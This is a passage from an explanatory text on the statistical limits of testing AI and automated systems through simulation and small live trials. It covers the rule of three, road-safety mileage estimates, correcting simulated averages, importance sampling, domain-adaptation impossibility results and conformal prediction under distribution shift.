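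Simulation is more convincing when the real population will also consist of AI agents, since a tester can run many copies of the actual model. Even then, the result may not apply to another model or setting. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before choosing, its average time with the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. Copies of the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

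### What a small live trial can measure

A live trial measures how real people respond, including in ways nobody thought to simulate. In the video example, the platform could show a forecast of 10 minutes to a random 5% of visitors. If each visitor responds only to what they see, this group will watch an average of 15 minutes and the others 10. Dividing the 5-minute difference by the 10-minute forecast gives the sensitivity of 0.5.

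This comparison fails if the system affects people through something they share. Suppose half of a robotaxi fleet gets new software that asks for help more often. The extra requests lengthen the wait for every car, so the two halves may have similar delays even though the new software has increased both. The company would learn more by updating every car in some cities and comparing those cities with others. Ezaki and colleagues similarly varied the number of agents between separate groups.

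A small trial can also point in the wrong direction. In groups of 20 agents, some received the warning and the rest received only the previous day's travel times.

| Agents warned | Travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 71 min |
| 5 of 20 | 65 min |
| 10 of 20 | 69 min |
| 15 of 20 | 80 min |
| 20 of 20 | 95 min |

A trial that warned a quarter of the agents would have shown a benefit of 6 minutes, but warning all of them added 24 minutes. Traffic is better balanced when a few agents avoid the popular road, but the other road becomes overcrowded when they all do. Developers who increase use in stages can look for such a reversal if they measure the whole group's results at each stage.

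The trial also has to last long enough for people to adapt. In the groups with 15 agents, the road the agents avoided accounted for 62% of people's choices in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% in rounds 31 to 40.

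## How much can simulation add to a statistical guarantee?

When failures are rare, adding simulated tests to a few real trials does little to lower the failure limit that a developer can guarantee. This is true even if the developer draws the real trials at random from the deployment conditions and those conditions don't change after release. Simulation is more useful for estimating the average performance of a system that fails fairly often.

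### Limits from trials without a failure

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who sees no failures can rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean result very unlikely. For 95% confidence, the limit is the rate at which a clean result has a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

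If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 real conversations without a failure, the limit is 1%. One failure in n trials raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. "95% confidence" means that a developer who always calculates the limit this way will set it below the true failure rate in at most 5% of tests.

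The trials have to be independent. If 300 conversations come from only 30 people, and the chatbot's success depends mostly on who is talking to it, the test provides little more information than 30 trials would, and the limit is closer to 10%.

ISO 21448, an international safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, gives the same rule as a distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. If A is the highest acceptable number of failures per kilometre and α is the accepted risk of passing a system that fails more often than that, the car has to drive −ln(α)/A kilometres without a failure. If it fails on the way, the developer has to start a new test, because extending the old one would raise the risk of passing such a system above α.

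*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the rule to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Most fleets that are safe enough to pass would need an even longer test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet ten times as safe would still fail about one test in four. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

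Requirements for aircraft are stricter still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would take an average of 114 years to produce their first failure.

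| Failure to rule out | Highest acceptable rate | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot error | 1 in 100 conversations | 300 conversations |
| Injury on the road | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Death on the road | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Flight computer failure | 1 in a billion ten-hour flights | 3 billion flights, or 3.4 million years |

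Developers cannot avoid this by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Bayesian methods can appear to shorten the test. They start from a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates seem plausible before the test. A prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives the same limit of 3/n. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to very low rates and yields a limit of about 1.9/n from the same clean trials. The test could then be 36% shorter, without any additional evidence about the system. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that choosing Bayesian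 statistics does not by itself justify less testing.

### Adding a million simulated runs

The aircraft figures assume testing at normal speed. A million simulated copies, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete 10 billion hours of operation in 100 hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their 1993 argument that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates before a system was in use. They accept that cheap computing now makes very long simulated tests possible. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software and the rule that judges each result are fully trustworthy.

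A simple inequality shows how much these doubts matter. If we could run every case both in simulation and in reality, each real failure would either fail in simulation too or be a false clearance. Therefore

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + false clearance rate.

The false clearance rate here is a share of all cases, whereas the risk Zhan and colleagues measured in smart homes is a share of simulated passes only. In Hickok's robot trials, 44.0% of runs failed in simulation and 25.3% were false clearances, which gives a limit of 69.3%. The real failure rate was 64.9%. The limit is 4.4 points higher because the inequality does not subtract false alarms.

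Suppose a system completes a million simulated runs without a failure. By the rule of three, its simulated failure rate is at most 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. But if 1% of cases are false clearances, which pass in simulation and fail in reality, the limit on the real failure rate is 1.0003%. A billion runs without a failure would still leave that limit just over 1%.

The developer would need about 3 million paired trials with no false clearances to show by direct comparison that false clearances are rarer than one in a million. Each pair includes a real trial, so if all 3 million real trials succeed, they establish the one-in-a-million limit without the simulator.

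Adding the simulator slightly weakens the guarantee, because it then depends on two estimates, either of which could be wrong. For 95% confidence overall, each estimate can have an error risk of only 2.5%, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7. The table assumes that every simulated and real run succeeds.

| Paired trials | Limit from the real trials alone, per million | Limit after adding a million simulated runs, per million |
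|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 12,300 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,230 |
| 3 million | 1 | 4.9 |

With unlimited simulated runs, the developer could reserve almost all of the error risk for the paired trials. The limit would then approach the limit from the real trials alone but could not fall below it.

The simulator can help when real failures are common enough to appear in the paired trials. Suppose 20 of 1,000 real trials fail and the same 20 cases fail in simulation, so there are no false clearances. Suppose also that a million further simulated runs have a failure rate of 2.0%. The upper limit on the real failure rate is 2.9% using the real trials alone and 2.4% when the simulator is included. The limit is lower because the paired trials provide evidence that the simulator reproduces real failures, which they could not do if nothing had failed.

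A developer can also argue from engineering knowledge that false clearances must be rare, without measuring them. The promise to users then rests on that argument. The paired studies of robots and cars give little reason to assume a rate as low as one in a million.

### Correcting a simulated average

Many tests have a more modest aim than proving that failures are rare. A robot developer may only want to know whether a new policy succeeds 60% or 80% of the time. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SureSim, which uses many simulated trials to estimate the average and a few paired trials to correct it.

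Let yᵢ be the real score and fᵢ the simulated score in the i-th of n paired trials, and let fⱼ be the simulated score in the j-th of N additional runs. The estimate of the real average is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ).

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of the additional simulated runs. In the paired trials, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality. The simulated success rate was 8 points too high on the pairs, so the estimate is 80% − 8% = 72%. This estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, provided that the pairs and the additional runs come from the same distribution of situations. SureSim's main version also includes the paired runs in the simulated average, which hardly changes the estimate when N is large.

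The uncertainty of the estimate depends mostly on how consistent the simulator's errors are. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

More simulated runs shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. With real trials alone, the variance would be Var(y)/n. The simulator therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do.

Suppose the example has 10,000 additional simulated runs and 100 pairs, of which 11 succeed only in simulation and 3 only in reality. The standard error is then 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 real trials alone. Without simulation, the developer would need about 155 real trials to get the same precision. But if the simulated and real results disagreed in 22 or more of the 100 pairs, with the same success rates, the simulator would no longer improve precision.

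Hickok's simulator would fail this test, although it ranked five systems correctly. The simulated and real results differed in 67 of his 225 pairs (30%). Across all pairs, the differences had a variance of 0.25 and the real scores had a variance of 0.23, so correcting a simulated average would have been less precise than using the real trials alone.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of these objects from photographs, and for the additional simulated runs they used models of up to 2,100 other objects from a public library. They tested two policies, one trained only to put a tomato on a plate and the other, π0, trained on putting seven kinds of object into a box. They scored each trial between 0 and 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

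A single simulated attempt often predicts a single real attempt poorly, because small differences in position can change the outcome. The researchers therefore averaged 20 simulated attempts from within a 2-centimetre square for each real starting position. They then calculated 90% confidence intervals from 60 pairs at a time, and worked out how many more real trials they would have needed to get an interval of the same width without simulation.

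| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of paired scores | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulated runs narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. In another check, with π0 on four positions, increasing the additional runs from 5,000 to 50,000 brought almost no improvement, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

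The last row of the table is the most relevant to safety. On the three easier positions, π0 almost always succeeded. The simulated average was only about 5 points too low, but the simulator could not predict which few attempts would fail. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so simulation could not reduce the uncertainty. A system ready for release should also fail rarely, which leaves few real failures for a simulator to predict.

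The results also show why the pairs and the additional runs have to come from the same distribution. On the four positions, π0's average simulated score was 82.0% for the paired objects and 77.2% for the library objects. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 78%, although the average real score was 82.5%. The gap may be due to chance, since 120 objects is a fairly small sample. But the library objects may also be harder to pick up, and SureSim's confidence interval does not account for such a difference. Badithela and colleagues would have preferred a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, but none exists.

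### Making rare events common

A simulator can spend most of its time on dangerous situations that rarely occur on the road. Importance sampling does this and then reweights the results, as in the correction for a shift in inputs. With p(x) as the probability of situation x in deployment and q(x) as its probability in the test, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ 1[run i fails] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

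Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car on one trip in 10,000, and the car fails to stop in 1% of these cases, so it fails on one trip in a million. An ordinary simulation would need 50 million trips to produce 50 failures. If the tester makes a pedestrian step out on half of all simulated trips, 10,000 trips are enough. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again one in a million.

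This makes the test 5,000 times faster, but the tester has to know how often pedestrians really step out. If it happens on one trip in 2,000, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that error. Badithela and colleagues mention earlier work that used importance sampling to judge the safety of self-driving software, and point out that errors in the assumed mix of situations can bias the results. The correction also doesn't fix false clearances, because it only changes how much each simulated failure counts.

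A test that concentrates on the wrong danger can miss most of the risk. Suppose the same car also fails on one in 100,000 trips without a pedestrian, for example because of glare. These failures are ten times as common as those with pedestrians, but there is a 95% chance that none will occur in the 5,000 simulated trips without a pedestrian. The tester would then report a failure rate of about one in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million.

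According to Betschinske and colleagues, the main difficulty is choosing a good test distribution, especially when many variables describe a situation. Some testers instead run a grid of cases, such as different speeds and distances, and assume that the car behaves similarly between the grid points. Earlier research has shown that this assumption does not always hold. The robot policy that failed when its target moved a few centimetres is one example.

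Engineers can also divide a rare failure into steps that are easier to measure. For example, an emergency braking system brakes without cause only if it first predicts a collision that is not going to happen. If these false predictions are much more common than false braking, a short road test can measure their rate. Engineers can then multiply that rate by the probability that a false prediction leads to braking, which they can estimate by running the software on recorded data. But this estimate may be wrong if the recordings come from an older car whose sensors produced different kinds of false prediction.

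In theory, backup systems allow an even larger reduction. If two systems each fail in one of 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail in one of 100 million. About 30,000 clean trials of each system would support the one-in-10,000 rate. But if 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, joint failures will occur about once in a million cases. Showing directly that joint failures are rarer than one in 100 million would take 300 million clean trials of both systems together. Butler and Finelli therefore argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low rates for which engineers most need it.

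Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including importance sampling, backup systems and simulated scenarios. They found that none could fully replace it.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, so a near failure counts the same as an easy success. Extreme-value methods also use how close each trial came to failure. They fit a curve to the most dangerous cases in a test and extend it to cases too rare to have occurred. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies that estimated collision rates from near misses in ordinary driving. The estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than counting collisions would, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision.

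Jones and colleagues use a similar idea for language models. A model's replies vary, so it may refuse a harmful request almost every time and still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers measure this probability, p, for each query in a test. They then convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For the highest scores, extreme-value theory suggests that

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

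The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to forecast the score of the most dangerous query in a larger set. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Chance that the most dangerous one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
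| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. To save computing time, the main experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence for each substance.

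The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. The method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

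These forecasts are more informative than a clean test result, but they are not upper limits. They were too low 34% of the time, while a 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues leave calculating uncertainty intervals to later work, so a developer does not know how large a safety margin to add.

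The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition because both sets came from one collection of queries, but real attackers may change their queries after seeing which ones fail. It further assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. A forecast for a service that receives billions of queries would have to extend the line far beyond the thousandfold range checked in the experiments.

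## Can any simulation bound failures under unforeseen change?

No test can put an upper bound on how often a system will fail in conditions that the tester neither included nor anticipated. Bounds from real trials hold only if the developer draws those trials at random from the deployment conditions, which is impossible if the conditions don't exist yet. To get a bound anyway, the developer has to assume something about how deployment can differ from the test, and the bound is only as reliable as that assumption.

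### Two worlds with the same test results

Suppose a company tests a self-driving car in simulated traffic without snow, and the car never crashes. This result is equally likely whether the car never crashes in snow or crashes on 20% of snowy trips, so any method that calculates an upper limit on the crash rate from the test results will give the same limit in both cases. If 90% of a customer's trips are in snow, the true crash rate is 0% in the first case and 18% in the second. A limit that holds in both cases must therefore be at least 18%.

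The 20% figure was arbitrary. The test is also consistent with every snowy trip ending in a crash, which raises the limit to 90%. If the customer might drive only in snow, the limit is 100%.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, also uses the example of snow and extends the argument to tests in which the dangerous situation is rare instead of absent. Let ε be its share of the test, δ its share of deployment, L the difference between the failure rates with and without it, and m the number of test runs. If a tester draws the runs at random and estimates the failure rate in deployment, the average error in at least one of the two worlds is no smaller than

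(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The table shows this minimum in percentage points for the car, with δ = 0.9 and L = 0.2.

| Simulated trips | No snow in the test | Snow on 1 trip in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 | less than 0.001 |

The formula understates the problem. Without any snow in the test, the tester can do no better than guess 9%, halfway between the two worlds, and will be 9 points off in either. The table shows that more runs eventually reveal how the car handles snow if the test includes even a little of it, but not if it includes none.

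A tester who thinks of snow can simulate as much of it as they like. The argument matters for changes nobody has thought of, such as a new kind of vehicle, or behaviour that people adopt in response to the system.

The argument holds unless the developer has a reason to rule out the worse world. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues more generally that success on a new distribution requires some relation between the observed environments and the new one. For example, the developer might know that every kind of situation in deployment also occurs in the test, or that the failure rate changes only gradually between similar situations. The second assumption is risky, since the robot policy X-VLA failed most tasks after the objects had moved by a few centimetres.

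Sometimes a developer knows of a mechanism that works in both simulation and deployment. A delivery robot whose motor cannot exceed walking speed, for example, will not drive into anyone at 50 kilometres an hour, whatever the weather. This limit holds under unforeseen change, but it comes from the motor's design and covers only one kind of harm.

Rice's theorem concerns a different obstacle. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But a developer has to assess one program, and engineers can prove useful properties of many individual programs. The two-worlds problem would remain even if the developer knew everything about the program. Suppose a car brakes whenever its sensor reports an obstacle within 30 metres. Anyone can work out how the car will respond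 to every possible reading, but not how often fog will make the sensor miss an obstacle.

### What carries over to a new setting

Research on domain adaptation studies models that learn in one setting, the source, and then work in another, the target. An example is a spam filter that learns from some people's email and then sorts someone else's. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every model in a given class,

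target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + λ.

Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error (source error plus target error) that any single model in the class achieves.

The proof compares the tested model with this best single model. If both have a low source error, they rarely disagree in the source. The divergence limits how much more often they can disagree in the target. If the best model also has a low target error, the tested model can't be wrong in the target much more often than the two disagree there.

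A developer can estimate the divergence without knowing any correct answers in the target, by training a model to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the model does, the larger the divergence. But λ depends on the correct answers. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of everyone's email, and the people in the source want them while the new user regards them as spam. Everyone receives the same kinds of email, so the divergence is zero. But any filter will sort newsletters wrongly in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 10%. A filter that makes no mistakes in the source will misclassify 10% of the new user's email, and the developer cannot tell this from the new inbox until the user marks some messages as spam. Similarly, a developer cannot tell from a list of the requests a chatbot will receive which of its answers will be wrong.

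Even the measurable part of the formula is often too uncertain to help. The full version adds an allowance for error in estimating the divergence from a sample. This allowance grows with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10 and 100,000 inputs from each setting, the allowance is about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. Large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension, so the formula gives no useful limit for them. And before an unforeseen change, the developer has no inputs from the target setting.

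A better learning method would still need these assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) covers every method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

| Assumptions about source and target | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Same relation between inputs and answers, small divergence | No |
| Same relation between inputs and answers, small λ | No |
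| Small divergence, small λ | Yes |

One proof uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with the answer 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points. Models that divide the line at a single threshold can barely separate the two sets, so the divergence between them is tiny. The relation between inputs and answers is also the same in both settings, because no point has two different answers. But the answers for the even-numbered points could be all 0 or all 1, and the available data fit both. Any learning method therefore has, on at least one of these two targets, at least a 50% chance of being wrong about half the points or more.

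Reweighting the training examples to resemble the target can increase the error. The researchers constructed two targets that differ only in their correct answers, which the learning method cannot see. With enough data, reweighting lowers the error from 100% to almost 0% on one target and raises it from 0% to almost 100% on the other.

Assuming that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same helps so little here because inputs rarely repeat. If no conversation ever occurs twice, it doesn't help to know that the same conversation would have the same correct answer. A later paper by Ben-David and Urner, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of the settings they studied, most of these examples could be unlabelled, which makes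 them easier to collect.

### Equal scores, different systems

Two systems with the same test results can also behave differently in the same new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the image classifier ResNet-50 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also trained 30 versions of a larger classifier, BiT, each time starting from a model that had already learned from a much larger collection of images. They then tested all the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted copies, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and places.

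| Test images | ResNet-50, average accuracy | ResNet-50, standard deviation | BiT, average accuracy | BiT, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

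The copies of each classifier were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but accuracy varied about 24 times as much among the copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images. A copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on distorted ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but differ elsewhere.

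They found the same problem in a medical system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten copies trained with different random seeds varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly for the new one. A hospital with that type of camera could get a better or worse system depending on the seed, and the standard test would not show which.

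Later work has found the effect in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, again changing only the seed. On other audiobook recordings, the share of words the copies got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers, it varied by 8.57 points, and the copy that had done best on audiobooks did worst. With a model four times as large and three seeds, the range was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

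More varied training data seems to reduce the seed's effect. With 460 hours of clear recordings, the seed affected differences between groups of speakers more than the degree of audio compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, including harder recordings, it did so in only six. The amount of data alone doesn't explain this drop, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings made the copies differ more.

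In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of separately trained copies of language models. Late in training, the copies of larger models became more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement came sooner for common words than for rare ones. This suggests that underspecification may be less severe in large language models, at least for familiar text. But copies that agree can share the same fault, so even perfect agreement would not limit failures in a new situation.

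### Is a model valid if it works for its purpose?

Earth scientists had a similar dispute in the 1990s about simulations of groundwater, climate and nuclear waste. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of an open system, meaning one that unknown factors can affect. In their example, someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family. The statement was sincere but incomplete, because it didn't allow for such an event.

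A correct prediction doesn't prove a model right, because several models can make the same prediction, and two errors in one model can cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues accept that many varied observations can make a model more credible. They call this confirmation, which is always partial. They also cite later checks showing that groundwater models that had reproduced past data well often made very poor predictions. They add that the same limits probably apply to many models in economics and artificial intelligence.

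Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replied that validation does not have to establish truth, only that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use under stated conditions. If the conditions change, the model has to be validated again. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, developed this view by defining a model as adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a particular way, in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose. For example, a model of coastal flooding might be adequate for predicting dangerous water levels two days ahead when trained forecasters use it in a climate like today's. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to AI systems by treating the users, environments and conditions of a test as part of the claim the test supports.

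Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They objected that if "adequate" means that a model satisfies a regulation, someone still has to show that the regulation is adequate. The reply does justify much useful testing, because a developer rarely needs a simulator that is right about everything. But it provides no bound on failures under unforeseen change. If the climate changes, the claim about the flood model stops applying without being refuted, and forecasters may not notice.

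### Limits that assume a maximum distance

A developer can try to state how much deployment may change. One measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Let P describe cases in the test and Q cases in deployment, where each case includes both the situation and its outcome. Failure is one such event, so

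failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate in the test + TV(P, Q).

If the system fails in 0.1% of test cases and the total variation is at most 5%, it will fail in at most 5.1% of cases in deployment. This is the lowest limit that the assumption allows, because the 5% could consist entirely of new cases in which the system fails. Even if the system never failed in the test, the limit would still be 5%.

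Other assumptions give different limits for the same test result.

| Assumption about deployment | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| Total variation of at most 1% | 1.1% |
| Total variation of at most 5% | 5.1% |
| No kind of case is more than five times as common as in the test | 0.5% |
| None | 100% |

The limit of 0.5% looks attractive, but the assumption behind it rules out any case that could not have occurred in the test.

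The 5% would be hard to justify. Data can show that the real distance is larger than assumed. In Hickok's robot trials, 44.0% of runs failed in simulation and 64.9% in reality, so the total variation distance was at least 20.9%. But data generally can't show that the distance is small enough because, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note, finite samples don't allow an accurate estimate of this kind of distance for arbitrary distributions. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 test conversations with 1,000 real ones and finds none that appear in both sets. This would happen if the two distributions had nothing in common, but also if they were identical and conversations never repeated.

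Total variation also ignores how similar two situations are. If an object sits in the same place in every test and always a centimetre away in deployment, the total variation is 100%. The formula then gives no useful limit, even for a robot that handles the change easily. Other measures count small movements as small changes, but they require the developer to assume that small movements cause few additional failures.

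The figure would also have to cover future conditions. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models in an environment that occasionally enters a crisis. A correction based on the share of crisis periods that actually followed had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the models' loss of performance in deployment. When the researchers instead estimated the chance of a crisis from the training data, the correlation was about 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The theory could explain failures afterwards, but the researchers could not tell from past data how much change was coming.

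### Simulating the shift itself

A tester can create particular shifts and measure their effects instead of assuming a distance. 3S Testing, a method published in 2023, does this for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. It trains a generative model on real records, then uses that model to produce artificial records for groups or conditions with too few real examples.

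Suppose a hospital's records come mostly from middle-aged patients, and a second hospital with older patients wants to use the same diagnostic model. The tester specifies older patients, and the generator produces plausible blood pressures, test results and diagnoses for them. If nobody knows the ages at the second hospital, the tester can vary the average age and see where accuracy starts to fall.

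Testing on artificial patients can reveal a weakness that an average over the original patients would hide. But the generator learned how age relates to illness from the original hospital's data, so its artificial patients will not reflect a new treatment or disease that changes that relationship. The generator is also least reliable for the kinds of patients that were rare in its training data, and these are often the patients the test is about.

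Experiments on shifts usually share this limitation, because researchers have to choose a shift before they can test it. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), researchers trained models so that forecasts of their worst failures would be more accurate. In one experiment, the prompts used to make the forecast came from a different mix than those in deployment. This increased the forecast error for nine of the ten original models, and the training reduced the error for all ten. But the training had used samples of the expected deployment prompts, so, as the paper notes, the experiment doesn't test an unforeseen shift.

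### Intervals that adjust to change

Conformal prediction instead attaches a margin of error to each prediction and guarantees how often the truth will fall within it.

Suppose a robotaxi company predicts how long trips will take and wants to be right 90% of the time. It records the errors on 99 past trips, sorts them by size and uses the 90th smallest as its margin. If the next trip comes from the same distribution as those trips, its duration has at least a 90% chance of falling within that margin of the prediction. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, because larger errors produce a wider margin.

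Now suppose 90 of the trips were in dry weather, with errors of up to 5 minutes, and nine were in heavy rain, with errors of 8 to 16 minutes. The margin is 5 minutes. If the service expands to a city where half of all trips are in heavy rain, the error will exceed the margin on about half of them.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this if the company knows the frequency ratios. If rain occurs on 10% of trips in the old city and 50% in the new one, each rainy trip gets a weight of 50/10 = 5 and each dry trip a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. The next trip also gets a weight, because its error might be larger than any recorded so far. If it is rainy, the total is

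90 × 0.56 + 9 × 5 + 5 ≈ 100.

The company now needs the smallest margin that covers 90% of the total weight. The dry trips contribute 50, and eight rainy trips contribute another 40, so the margin is the eighth-smallest rainy error, 15 minutes.

If the company gets the ratios wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For conditions that were very rare in the old data, the method gives a valid but useless answer. Suppose it snowed on one trip in 1,000 in the old city and snows on 30% of trips in the new one. A snowy trip has a weight of 300, more than the combined weight of all the recorded trips, and the margin becomes infinite. If it never snowed in the old city, the ratio is undefined.

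Frequency ratios also can't correct for a change in the relation between situations and outcomes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examined classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough to meet a promised level of precision, the share of answers that are correct. When the share of requests outside the system's subject rose to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact frequencies raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another experiment, the correct answers changed while the requests stayed the same, so the ratios were all 1 and contained no information about the change. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped when the change was small, but with a larger change the recalibrated system stopped answering.

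Adaptive conformal prediction needs no frequency ratios. It adjusts the margin after each outcome. Let aₜ be the miss rate that the method aims for on trip t, and let missₜ be 1 if the actual duration falls outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With a long-run target of 10%, the rule is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g · (0.1 − missₜ),

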